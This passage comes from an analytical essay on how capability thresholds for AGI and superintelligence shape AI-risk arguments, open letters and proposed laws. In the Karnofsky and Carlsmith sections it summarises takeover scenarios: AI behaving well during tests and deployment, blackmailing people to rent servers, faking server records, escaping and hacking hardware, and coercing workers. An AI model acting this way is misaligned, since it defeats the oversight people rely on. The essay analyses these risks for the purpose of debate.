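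He takes these figures from a report by Cotra that uses the human brain to estimate how much computation AI will need. He chose figures for AI that arrives fairly early, around 2036, and says that the report's central estimates would give later dates and even more copies. But the result is only as good as the two inputs:

| Operations for training | Copies for a year at 10^14 operations per second | Copies for a year at 10^15 operations per second |
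|---|---|---|
| 10^30 | 320 million | 32 million |
| 10^29 | 32 million | 3.2 million |

The lowest figure is close to Chan and colleagues' estimate for one leading developer's existing computing power. A few million tireless experts would be formidable, but they would be far fewer than the world's population.

People of working age would still outnumber 300 million copies by about sixteen to one. Karnofsky calls 300 million a starting point. The copies could earn money to rent more hardware and find ways to run more copies on the same chips, so there might soon be billions. He suggests that each could have the skills of an unusually well-paid scientist, engineer or trader. This threshold is higher than it first seems, because most remote workers could not do those jobs. His argument does not need superintelligence, but a forecast of AI that does most jobs as well as a typical worker is not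 enough to support it.

Karnofsky also assumes that the copies are hostile and work together, and leaves the reasons to later essays. He argues only that such a population could win if it attacked us. He thinks this is enough to justify worry, since very few things could end civilisation even if they tried.

Karnofsky argues that switching off the servers might not stop hostile AI systems. He expects them to behave well while companies spread them through the economy, perhaps putting them in charge of robots and weapons. The systems could then secure a base, for example by persuading or blackmailing people to rent servers for them, or by faking the records of what a company's own servers were doing. Even if people ran only a few copies, most of the world's chips would still be available to a system that escaped and hacked into them.

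Another objection is that AI systems belonging to different companies and countries would keep each other in check. Karnofsky replies that this would not help if the systems sided with one another against us. That is true, but it assumes the coordination that the objector doubts. His calculation shows that having many copies could make up for a lack of superintelligence, but it gives no reason to expect hundreds of millions of copies to share a goal that their owners oppose.

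### Carlsmith's fixed threshold

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith makes such assumptions explicit and gives each one a probability. He considers systems with three properties. First, a system has advanced capability if it "outperforms the best humans on some set of tasks" that "when performed at advanced levels grant significant power in today's world". His examples include scientific research, military and business strategy, hacking and persuasion. Second, the system makes and carries out plans to achieve objectives. Third, it has strategic awareness, meaning that it understands the world well enough to represent what it would gain from power over people. AlphaGo plans its moves but lacks strategic awareness.

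Carlsmith calls systems with all three properties APS systems, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware". His argument has six premises about the period up to 2070.

| Premise | Probability, given the earlier premises |
|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| 3. It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
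| 4. Some deployed APS systems seek power in such ways and together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| 5. Some of this power-seeking grows until practically all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| 6. This loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying Carlsmith's probabilities gives about 5 per cent. He raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent in May 2022, and he warns that all the numbers are unstable.

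Carlsmith's argument does not equivocate, because it keeps the same capability threshold throughout. Premises 1 to 4 use the same definition of APS systems, premise 5 is about the power-seeking in premise 4, and premise 6 is about the result of that power-seeking. Carlsmith does not think that the APS threshold is sufficient for catastrophe. He deliberately set it low enough to include some systems that might not be very threatening even in large numbers, and he doubts that any good threshold is both necessary and sufficient for danger. The probabilities of the later premises reflect the uncertainty about whether APS systems would cause a catastrophe. Someone who thinks that APS systems would be too weak to defeat us can lower the 40 per cent in premise 5 and keep the rest of the argument.

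The evidence for premise 1 could still introduce a switch between thresholds. Carlsmith cites forecasts of transformative AI, of AGI and of machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. If "human workers" includes the best ones, machines of the last kind would have advanced capability. But they might lack the other two properties, planning and strategic awareness, since Carlsmith allows that collections of specialised systems could do such work without them.

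APS is a minimum, so some APS systems might be far above the threshold by 2070, and premise 5 would be true even if only those systems disempowered humanity. The 40 per cent estimate for premise 5 therefore combines the chance that systems near the threshold would be enough with the chance that much stronger ones would arrive in time. Anyone who uses the final estimate as evidence that AI is dangerous as soon as it reaches the APS threshold overlooks that the estimate partly depends on progress beyond it.

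Carlsmith notes that a system can beat the best individuals without beating the best organisations when those organisations have the best technology and AI that people can trust. He introduces his argument with a picture of agents "much more intelligent than humans", and says in a footnote that this picture may require fuller automation of human abilities than his definition does. A reader who still has that picture in mind at premise 5 will probably assign too high a probability for systems that only just meet the definition.

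Later restatements can omit the definition. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) lists Carlsmith's premises alongside its own, one of which is that some "capable, misaligned AI systems" will seek power. On its own, that premise does not specify how capable the systems must be.

#### Dangerous without being AGI

Carlsmith's definition covers AI with very uneven abilities, because the AI has to outperform humans only on "some set of tasks". A system could surpass every human at hacking and persuasion and still be unable to assemble furniture or learn a new trade. Many definitions of AGI would exclude it, but it would be an APS system if it also understood its strategic position and could make plans.

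How dangerous an AI with uneven abilities would be depends on whether its weaknesses get in the way. To take over, it would have to obtain money and hardware, avoid detection and respond to opponents over a long period. One serious weakness might ruin the attempt, though the AI might pay or persuade people to do what it could not. A single attack with a pathogen requires fewer abilities, and a human attacker could supply the missing ones. It is therefore easier to argue that uneven abilities are enough for a particular kind of attack than for loss of control. Some AI companies' safety rules already refer to specific dangerous capabilities instead of AGI.

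### AI that could survive without people

After disagreeing with Dean Ball about whether Claude Opus 4.5 was AGI, Cotra (2026) proposed a milestone in *Self-sufficient AI* that she hoped would be more concrete. She asks when AI systems and the infrastructure they run on could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. They would have to maintain power stations and buildings, mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers and then chips, and build the robots that do all this. Eventually they would have to invent new technology as their old supplies ran out.

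This threshold depends on what people use AI for as well as on what AI can do. If AI could run power stations but people still ran them, the AI might not survive if all humans died. Cotra considers this dependence on use an advantage of the definition. She expects AI companies and chip manufacturers to automate their work as soon as they can, and thinks anyone who expects otherwise has a real disagreement with her about the future.

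She is interested in the milestone because of its connection with extinction. If AI systems killed everyone before they were self-sufficient, they would also destroy themselves, because nobody would keep the power on. Self-sufficiency is therefore necessary for AI to kill all humans and survive, but it is not sufficient, since self-sufficient AI systems might have no reason to harm anyone. AI could also cause extinction before it was self-sufficient, if a system had a goal that did not require its own survival or if a person used AI as a weapon.

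Ajeya Cotra thinks AI could take over before it is self-sufficient. In Planned Obsolescence, she suggests that AI systems might control the world while people still did key physical work for them, or might manipulate and coerce people into building what they needed. She therefore says developers should not wait for self-sufficiency before adopting safety measures. In a later post, she describes a stage well past bare self-sufficiency, when every country relies on fully automated armed forces and AI could trivially take over. Takeover might therefore be possible before self-sufficiency but easy only long after it, so predicting when AI will become self-sufficient is different from predicting when it will take over.

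#### Robots, repairs and tacit knowledge

*How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* is a debate between Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, about when AI could become self-sufficient. Cotra thought this was more likely than not within ten years. Lee gave it less than a 10 per cent chance within twenty years. His median estimate was fifty years, and he thought there was a 10 or 20 per cent chance that it would never happen.

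Lee argued that physical technology takes longer than people expect. Six years earlier, he had written that Starship's small delivery robots seemed about to appear everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots are still not everywhere. He thinks that humanoid robots lack the dexterity of human hands and are too expensive to maintain. He expects it to take ten to twenty years after someone builds a good prototype to produce a hundred million or a billion cheap, reliable ones.

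Cotra replied that the main problem with humanoid robots is their lack of intelligence, which is improving quickly, and that companies already make thousands or tens of thousands of them. If companies make 10,000 this year, double production every year, and no robot wears out, there will be 10,000 × (2^*n* − 1) robots after *n* years. The total would be about 10 million after ten years, but it wouldn't reach a hundred million until the 14th year or a billion until the 17th. Cotra says that an AI civilisation of reasonable size would need millions of bodies, so even this trend could fit her forecast. It is too slow on Lee's numbers, and the total would be almost meaningless if robots broke down every week.

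Lee also doubted that AI would have the necessary knowledge. He thought that if everybody in the semiconductor industry disappeared, leaving their machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers know things about particular machines that nobody has written down. Cotra answered that companies would train AI on such work because automating it would be profitable, and that sufficiently intelligent AI could work out the rest from textbooks and trial and error. Her first answer is convincing for the most valuable jobs in a chip factory, but less so for the many small suppliers earlier in the supply chain, where companies have less reason to automate. For those suppliers, she relies on robots becoming much more general.

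Lee expected many jobs to end up 95 to 99 per cent automated, with a person doing the rest. Cotra guesses that AI currently depends on tens of millions of people. If the number were 30 million and automation removed 99 per cent of the work, the remaining work would still fill 300,000 jobs. Lee pointed out that this work would also be scattered around the world, so a mine in Chile, for example, would need somebody there.

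These are good reasons to expect AI to depend on people for a long time, but they do much less to rule out a takeover. Lee accepted that, a decade or more before robots could do everything, AI could in theory make all of a society's major decisions, with people wearing cameras and earpieces to carry out its instructions. He thought this would take tens of millions of people, and hoped they would refuse. Cotra would like researchers to track how many people AI still needs. If the number fell to thousands or hundreds, AI would need to coerce or recruit only a small group.

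Her ten-year forecast for self-sufficiency, however, allows for superintelligence. In one route she considers, superintelligent systems in a data centre direct laboratory research and develop tiny machines that copy themselves. Anyone who cites her date while arguing that danger does not need superintelligence would have to leave out that route.

### Whether capability gives AI power

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no level of capability is enough by itself for catastrophe. In AI Snake Oil, they define capability as the capacity to solve specified tasks correctly and power as the ability to modify the environment. Capability is a property of the AI system, while power depends on what people allow the system to do. An AI that could invest a company's money better than any human has no power over the money until someone gives it access to the account.

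They illustrate the confusion with a definition of "powerful AI" by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Amodei starts with abilities, such as proving unsolved theorems and writing very good novels. He then adds that the system can act on the internet, give instructions to people, order materials and direct experiments. A system could have all of those abilities without any of these permissions.

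Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that there is no critical point at which people can no longer stay in control. They say that however capable AI becomes, we can keep it as a tool and refuse to let it operate without human oversight. They expect companies to do this because deploying poorly supervised AI is bad for business, and they want regulators to strengthen that incentive where necessary. They say products from self-driving cars to AI assistants have followed this pattern, and they see no reason for it to change when AI passes an arbitrary point called AGI. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical response, notes that Narayanan and Kapoor also expect controlling AI to become a growing part of people's jobs.

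Several of the gaps Grace identifies support this objection. AI systems might have no property, votes or legal rights, and their owners would normally receive whatever the systems earned. Intelligence is only one of many sources of power. Grace cites estimates that people with an IQ of 130 earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ. She also applies the standard argument for AI risk to corporations, which can do far more than any individual and pursue goals that differ from ours. They cause serious problems, but people do not generally expect them to end humanity. Carlsmith suggests that human abilities and values constrain corporations in ways that would not apply to an organisation made up entirely of AI.

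The main problem for Narayanan and Kapoor is that people who can withhold power from AI systems may decide not to. Carlsmith imagines that scientists breed chimpanzees more intelligent than humans and keep them in a laboratory. The chimpanzees can design vaccines, cure cancer and devise winning political and military strategies. Even people who knew the risks would be tempted to use them, and those who refused would lose elections, customers or wars to those who accepted their help. The more organisations acquired such chimpanzees, the more likely it would be that at least one was careless. Business incentives might not prevent this, because companies mainly avoid systems that visibly misbehave, and an AI system with the goal of being deployed would have a reason to behave well during tests.

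Some capabilities, such as hacking and persuasion, are also ways of getting power, because a system that is good enough at them may obtain access that nobody meant to give it. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that its success still depends on security measures, which people design. Carlsmith agrees that a system's hacking ability matters relative to the defences of its own time. Capability and power therefore remain distinct, but withholding access protects less against a system that can get around the restrictions. An argument that a capability is sufficient for danger has to specify what the AI can do, what access it will have and what defences it will face.

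AI Futures Project disputes the claim that controlling AI is enough to keep people safe, even without giving it the right goals. But its main disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor is about self-improvement. It expects AI to start improving itself within two to ten years and to become so capable that present judgements about what it cannot do will no longer matter. If this forecast is right, it answers people who think AI will stay weak enough to control. However, this argument relies on a progress bridge and gives no reason to think AI would be dangerous if it stopped improving at the human level.

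## Open letters, executive orders and safety rules

Lawmakers and campaigners have to choose a level of AI capability to act on before anyone has settled which levels are dangerous. Their texts therefore contain two thresholds: the level that triggers a pause, ban or inspection, and the level at which the danger they cite would arise. There may be a good reason to set the first below the second. Most people who break a speed limit don't crash, and a rule meant to prevent superintelligence may have to cover much weaker systems to apply in time. The difference is a fault when the evidence concerns only the higher level and nobody explains why the rule should start at the lower one.

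### The pause letter of March 2023

About a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Its open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), gathered more than 31,000 signatures.

The letter opens by claiming that AI systems with "human-competitive intelligence" can pose profound risks. It adds that current systems are becoming human-competitive at general tasks. It then asks whether to let machines flood our information channels with propaganda, to automate away all the jobs, to develop nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", and to risk losing control of our civilisation.

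These dangers require different levels of AI capability. The language models of 2023 could already write propaganda, but automating all the jobs would take AI that can do every job, and replacing humanity might take more still. A reader could accept that GPT-4 competed with people at exams and essays without having any reason to think that its successor might replace us. Fortune's (2023) report on the letter distinguished people who feared for jobs from those who feared that such systems were a step towards AI that might exceed human intelligence. The second fear depends on a progress bridge, which the letter only hints at in the phrase "ever more powerful digital minds".

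The letter does contain parts of a better argument. The signatories said that nobody could understand, predict or reliably control the new systems, and that larger models had capabilities that emerged unexpectedly. If developers can't tell what the next model will be able to do, they may discover a dangerous ability only after they have created it. Safety rules also take time to write, and the signatories wanted laboratories to spend the six-month pause writing them. This argument can hold even if the next model is unlikely to be superintelligent, but the chance of serious harm must be large enough to justify the delay, and the letter doesn't estimate that chance. It also doesn't define "more powerful", so a laboratory could have disputed whether its new model was covered.

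No leading company paused. Developers have since trained many models far more capable than GPT-4, and people have not lost control of civilisation, so the threshold for the pause was well below the level of the gravest danger. A pause could still have been useful, because its purpose was to have safety rules ready before AI reached that level.

#### The works behind the first sentence

A note to the letter's opening claim lists 12 works as "extensive research". Four are mainly about AI that existed at the time or was close, and cover the harms of large language models, their effects on the labour market, and ways near-term AI could worsen other threats to humanity. Seven, including Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI, are mainly about much more advanced systems. The remaining work, Brian Christian's *The Alignment Problem*, covers both.

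The works on existing and near-term AI directly support the opening claim, but Bostrom's account of superintelligence doesn't show that human-competitive systems are dangerous.

Some of the strongest objections to the letter came from researchers whose work it cited. The first work cited is *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper about the environmental cost of large language models, the biases they pick up and readers' tendency to see understanding in their output. Its listed authors, Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, replied that the real harms came from how companies used existing systems, and that the letter distracted from these harms by adding to the hype. Bender said their paper had warned against claiming that such models have human-competitive intelligence. Shiri Dori-Hacohen, who co-wrote the cited paper on near-term AI as a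 risk factor, told Reuters that AI doesn't need to reach human level to worsen dangers such as nuclear war and climate change.

Max Tegmark, the institute's president, answered that citing someone meant only that they supported that particular sentence, not the whole letter. This is a fair standard, but the letter only partly meets it. Dori-Hacohen's work supports the claim that human-competitive AI can pose profound risks, since she thinks weaker AI already does. Bender and her colleagues' paper is weak support for that claim, because they attributed the danger to what people do with systems that lack such intelligence. The organisers defended the letter more broadly in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023), saying that they didn't expect full consensus on such difficult issues and were glad that many leading AI scientists had signed despite some disagreement. That explains why people with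 different worries could sign the same letter, but not which level of AI the letter was about.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025, the institute published a much shorter statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is both strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can proceed "safely and controllably". According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, the early signatories included five Nobel laureates and the two most cited scientists of all time. The institute's website later showed more than 134,000 signatures.

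An introduction to the Statement describes superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The signatories want the ban to apply at this level, and they describe the dangers of AI at the same level, including loss of control and extinction. Unlike the pause letter, the Statement therefore doesn't switch thresholds.

The threshold is so high that the ban could miss a harm the introduction also mentions, "human economic obsolescence". This could begin with AI that does most jobs but is still far from outperforming everyone at everything. Someone who cites unemployment as a reason for the ban needs to explain why AI wouldn't cause it before superintelligence, or accept that the ban would come too late to prevent it.

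It is also unclear when a company starts *developing* superintelligence. A signatory emphasised in Asia Times that leading companies say superintelligence is their goal. If having that goal counts as development, the ban could apply to a project years before any of its models reached the threshold. But if only the finished system counts, officials would have to recognise superintelligence as soon as it appeared, and it might already be too late to stop it.

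#### Asking the public

The institute also commissioned a poll of 2,000 American adults, in which 64 per cent wanted developers never to build superhuman AI, or not to build it until someone had proved it safe and controllable. "Superhuman" is looser than the Statement's definition. Respondents might have pictured a machine somewhat better than the best person, or one better than everybody together, the two meanings that Grace separates. The poll report also discussed "expert-level" AI, which falls short of the Statement's threshold.

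The conditions differ as well. Someone can think developers should wait for proof of safety without wanting a legal prohibition that also depends on public support. The poll is good evidence that many Americans want caution about very advanced AI, but weaker evidence that 64 per cent would support the Statement if they read its definition and both of its conditions.

### A bill that may start below superintelligence

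On 3 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders announced that he would seek a permanent ban on superintelligence. OpenAI released its Astra model the same day, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it might be powerful enough to qualify as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Sanders and Representative Greg Casar published the bill three weeks later.

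A summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines a system as superintelligent if its abilities "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks, or if someone could easily modify it to have such abilities. A system also qualifies if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

The first definition covers systems much less capable than those the Statement covers. It requires a system to match people on a broad range of tasks, while the Statement requires it to significantly outperform all people on essentially all tasks. Many people would use the term AGI for a system that only just met the first definition. If Brockman was right about Astra, the ban might already apply to a product on sale, and breaking it could bring up to 20 years in prison. But when Sanders explained the ban to the Associated Press, he spoke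 about AI that becomes smarter than human beings and could act outside human control. That is a reason to ban the stronger kind of system, but extending the ban to systems that only match people requires a sufficiency bridge or a progress bridge.

*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) described a system that "exceeds human cognitive ability", and an announcement from Sanders's office described systems that surpass human intelligence. Neither mentioned that, according to the summary, matching people could be enough.

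The second definition has no such gap, because it covers any system able to disempower humanity, whatever else the system can or can't do. But it is hard to apply in practice. Nobody can safely test whether a system could overthrow a government by letting it try, so inspectors would have to rely on indirect evidence.

The bill therefore also bans "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), these include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify one's own functions. The word "precursor" implies that all of these are early stages of superintelligence. Self-modification may be one, since it could start a process of self-improvement. Help with biological weapons is better understood as a danger in its own right, because lawmakers would have good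 reason to stop a system that offered it even if that system never led to superintelligence.

### When "Super Intelligence" means all AI

Six days after the bill appeared, President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", or SI. The week before, he had told the United Nations that "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. Croxton (2026) pointed out in *'Super Intelligence'* that the name was already a technical term with another meaning.

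The change applies to agencies' correspondence, websites, reports and other non-statutory documents, and doesn't alter the law. The order defines Super Intelligence as whatever already counts as artificial intelligence under federal law (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). The U.S. Code's *Definitions* require only a machine-based system that pursues objectives set by people and can "make predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments", so a spam filter qualifies. The order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*).

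The order justifies the new name by praising the capabilities of "today's frontier systems", which it says do much more than imitate or automate parts of human intelligence. But it applies the name to every AI system, including ones that plainly don't fit that description.

| Where the term appears | Systems it covers |
|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks |
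| Sanders and Casar's summary | AI that matches or exceeds humans across a broad range of tasks, or could disempower humanity |
| White House order | All AI, from spam filters to the most capable models |

Giella reports that the Department of Energy has announced awards to "advance the frontiers of Super Intelligence for science". Someone could combine that announcement with the usual warning about superintelligence:

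1. The Department of Energy is paying scientists to advance Super Intelligence.
2. Superintelligence would be beyond human control.
3. So the Department of Energy is paying scientists to advance something beyond human control.

The first line is true in the federal sense, which includes software for simulating chemical separations. The second is at least arguable in the Statement's sense. The conclusion doesn't follow, because the two lines are about different things. The words differ in print only by a space and two capital letters, and they sound the same in speech.

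The confusion can also make AI seem safer than it is. Agencies have used Super Intelligence in the federal sense for decades, mostly without serious harm, so a careless official might conclude that superintelligence is nothing to worry about. Anyone who read the Statement with the federal definition in mind would think that 134,000 people wanted to ban spam filters. A bill that defines its own terms, as Sanders and Casar's does, prevents this confusion in court but not in headlines or opinion polls.

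Some officials have refused to use the new name. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence". Representative Ted Lieu predicted that Congress would not use "SI" except for a large language model that was superintelligent or close to it. That exception would still apply the name to some models that are not yet superintelligent. Federal agencies have mostly complied, though Giella found both names on the same government web pages.

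### Computing power as an early trigger

The computing power used to train a model is much easier to measure than the model's intelligence, so lawmakers often use computing power as a proxy for intelligence. A limit meant to prevent superintelligence has to be low enough to cover some systems that are not superintelligent, because nobody knows exactly how much computing power a superintelligent one would need.

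Senate bill S.2938, introduced in 2025 by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would subject "advanced" AI systems to federal evaluation. According to a summary by Congress Docket, a system counts as advanced if it was trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The bill defines artificial superintelligence separately, by superhuman performance and long-term autonomy, so a system can exceed the compute threshold without being classed as superintelligent.

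Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* calls the bar deliberately high, since it is meant to spare routine commercial AI. It could still be low relative to superintelligence. Suppose that training a superintelligent system with today's methods would take at least 10^28 operations, and that better algorithms cut this requirement to a third every year. The limit of 10^26 starts out a hundred times lower. The margin would disappear after

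log(100) / log(3) ≈ 4.2 years.

After that, a developer could train a superintelligent system without reaching the limit. The 10^28 figure is invented, and if the true requirement were 10^27, the margin would last only about two years. Under the bill, the Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition of an advanced system, but both houses of Congress would have to approve it. LawAI, a legal research organisation, responds to the complaint that numerical thresholds are arbitrary by noting that a speed limit of 65 miles per hour is arbitrary too. It adds that regulators need to update thresholds as technology advances, which is harder if each change needs a vote.

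How much evidence a limit needs depends on what happens to the systems above it. A restriction is worth its cost if

*p* × *H* > *C*,

where *p* is the chance that the restriction would prevent a catastrophe, *H* is the harm the catastrophe would do, and *C* is the cost of the restriction. Take a harm of $10 trillion, which is modest for a global disaster. An inspection that costs $10 million is worthwhile if *p* is above one in a million. A ban that costs $10 billion is worthwhile only if *p* is above one in a thousand. A threshold that is reasonable for inspections may therefore be too low for a ban. In both cases, *p* has to be the chance of preventing a catastrophe by restricting systems above the limit, so an estimate of how dangerous superintelligence would be is only part of it.

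#### Power, racks and cooling

Sanders's draft *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (March 2026) uses a different proxy. It would halt the construction and upgrading of AI data centres until Congress passed certain laws. A site counts as an AI data centre if companies use it to develop or run AI models "at scale", which the draft doesn't define. It also counts if it can draw more than 20 megawatts and either supplies at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack of servers or uses liquid to cool its hardware.

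If each chip needs 2 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, and performs 10^15 useful operations per second, a 20-megawatt site could run 10,000 chips and perform 10^19 operations per second. It would take about four months to reach S.2938's training threshold of 10^26 operations and about 32 years to reach 10^28. On these assumptions, the draft would stop the construction of sites that could train an advanced model but were much too small to train a superintelligent one.

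This could be a sound safety margin if the aim were to slow everything that leads to superintelligence, because companies can combine sites and future chips will be faster. The draft doesn't make that argument. It lists warnings about very different things, including the loss of half of all white-collar jobs and Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI will wipe us out. It also quotes the pause letter and the Statement on Superintelligence. Signing the Statement meant supporting a ban on superintelligence, not a halt to building data centres that run today's chatbots. To use the Statement as support for such a halt, Sanders has to assume that these data centres would bring superintelligence closer, for example by earning money for larger training runs.

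The same limit does not depend on that premise when the harm comes from the data centre itself. The moratorium would also remain until Congress ensured that new sites did not raise people's electricity bills or damage the environment. A limit measured in megawatts suits these harms well, because a 20-megawatt site uses the same amount of electricity whether its chips train a superintelligent system or generate pictures.

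### Rules about particular capabilities

Regulators can also avoid the terms AGI and superintelligence by naming the abilities that worry them. In July 2025, a California State Assembly committee proposed combining this approach with a computing-power threshold in SB 53, a state bill on AI safety. Developers would have duties under the bill if they used enough computing power and had annual revenue of at least $100 million, which the final law raised to $500 million. Under the committee's amendments, these developers would have to publish their own capability thresholds, disclose when a model passed one and record what they did in response.

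Companies had already written their own thresholds of this kind. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two levels, High and Critical, in each of three areas. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches High if it gives someone with only basic training meaningful help in creating a known threat. It reaches Critical if it could help an expert create a dangerous new one. In AI self-improvement, a model reaches High if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. One sign of Critical is that a generation of model improvement takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months in a row. The framework requires safeguards before release for High models and during development for Critical ones.

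These thresholds rest on different kinds of premise. The biological threshold relies on a sufficiency bridge, since a model that helps a novice make a weapon is dangerous even if it can do nothing else. The self-improvement threshold mostly relies on a progress bridge, since a model that speeds up research fivefold might harm nobody directly but could soon lead to models that do. Someone who doubts that an intelligence explosion is possible can therefore reject the self-improvement threshold and still accept the biological one.

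It is hard to hold companies to their promises to pause. Sanders's office quotes Meta and OpenAI as saying in 2025 that they would stop development if their technology went beyond what they could operate safely and they had no safeguards in place. It also quotes a 2023 commitment by Anthropic to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" in similar circumstances. The office says none of the three has taken meaningful steps to back this up. The promises depend on how a model's abilities compare with its safeguards, rather than on a fixed level of capability. A company that believes its safeguards have improved can therefore go on to develop a much more capable model, and outsiders can challenge that decision only if they can examine the safeguards too.

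*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, similarly advises governments to judge AI by what it can do in cyberattacks, virology and AI research, because people disagree about what AGI means. A government that followed this advice would ask whether Astra could help an amateur grow a virus or shut down a power grid, without having to decide whether Brockman was right to say that Astra might be AGI. It could then restrict access to those abilities while hospitals and schools used the rest.

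Any such list is limited to the dangers its writers thought of. A system might stay below every threshold on the list and still gain power because companies and governments let it make their decisions. Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, has since warned about superintelligence that is "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field", which is far beyond anything on the list. The entry for fully autonomous AI research would give governments an early trigger for that danger too, if such research is what leads to superintelligence and if they have enough time to act before it does.

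## Arguments that the risk is small because AGI is here, or far off

Switching thresholds can also make AI look safer than it is. One argument of this kind starts from the claim that AGI already exists:

1. AGI has arrived.
2. Nothing terrible has happened.
3. So the warnings about AGI were wrong.

Another starts from nearly the opposite claim:

1. AGI is undefined, impossible or a long way off.
2. So catastrophic risk from AI is a distraction.

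Each argument leaves out a premise. The argument that AGI is already here depends on the warnings having been about the kind of AGI that has arrived. The argument that AGI is far off depends on AGI being the only kind of AI that could cause a catastrophe.

### The case that AGI has arrived

In the Nature essay *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue that today's large language models are AGI. They start from a common definition of general intelligence as the ability to do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". They accept that any exact threshold is arbitrary, but think we can recognise clear cases. People have general intelligence, for example, and a pocket calculator doesn't, although it is superhuman at arithmetic. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a report on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, quotes parts of the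 essay.

Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes the three tiers of evidence they use.

| Tier | Evidence | Do leading models meet it, according to Chen and colleagues? |
|---|---|---|
| Turing-test level | Basic literacy and adequate conversation | Yes |
| Expert | Gold medals at olympiads, PhD-level problem-solving in several fields, competent creative and practical reasoning | Yes |
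| Superhuman | Revolutionary scientific breakthroughs | Not claimed |

Chen and colleagues deliberately set a threshold that individual people can pass, so they don't require the third tier, which few people would meet. They also say that general intelligence doesn't require perfection, mastery of every task, a human-like mind or superintelligence. Chen told Johnson that the debate "often conflates general intelligence with superintelligence".

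Critics say the essay itself switches thresholds. In the comments on Daily Nous, Daniel Story points out that it first defines AGI by the tasks humans can do. When it answers the objection that language models have no bodies, it appeals to a disembodied alien that talks to us by radio, which most people would call intelligent. But such an alien might be unable to do many human cognitive tasks, such as those that involve controlling a body. Another commenter, Will Conner, says the same passage equivocates between "intelligence" and "general intelligence". *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post about the essay, says it slips from "general intelligence" to "AGI".

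These objections seem fair. Olympiad medals and PhD-level answers are good evidence of expert ability in several fields, but not of ability at almost all cognitive tasks. Around the time the essay appeared, Todd noted that almost anyone could do better than the best systems at running a project for more than about two days.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin objects that good answers don't prove intelligence. In principle, an enormous look-up table could give the right reply to anything a person typed without being intelligent. He may be right about intelligence, but this makes little difference to risk. If a look-up table could find and exploit flaws in a power grid's software, it could still cause a blackout.

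### The reply that "AGI" has lost its original meaning

In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus expand the reply they published in Nature. They say that AGI originally meant robust, flexible competence across a wide range of environments, including unfamiliar ones, and that people have since weakened the term by defining it as high benchmark scores or the ability to do a large share of paid work. They see no evidence that any system has met the original standard.

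They argue that a system can do well on a test without having the ability the test is supposed to measure. A chatbot called Eugene Goostman reportedly passed a Turing test by exploiting gullible judges. Medical models have given correct answers even when key information was missing, and have become unreliable after small changes to the questions. In a study of news sources, language models often gave the same reliability ratings as people, but were confident when people withheld judgment because the evidence was poor.

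This evidence bears on risk as well as on the definition. A system that fails whenever conditions change would be bad at strategy, even if it did well in exams. Their economic evidence is weaker. They cite an estimate that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.66 per cent over ten years, but productivity could grow slowly even if AI were very capable, because firms can be slow to adopt it.

Quattrociocchi and his co-authors used mathematical examples that are now out of date. They discounted language models' solutions to some of the problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, because some of the problems had stayed open through obscurity and the models had mainly recombined existing techniques. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, which asks whether the standard equations of fluid flow always have well-behaved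 solutions. An internal model produced the proof, and OpenAI then used its Astra model to formalise and verify it, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). The problem is one of the most famous in mathematics, so obscurity cannot explain why it had stayed open.

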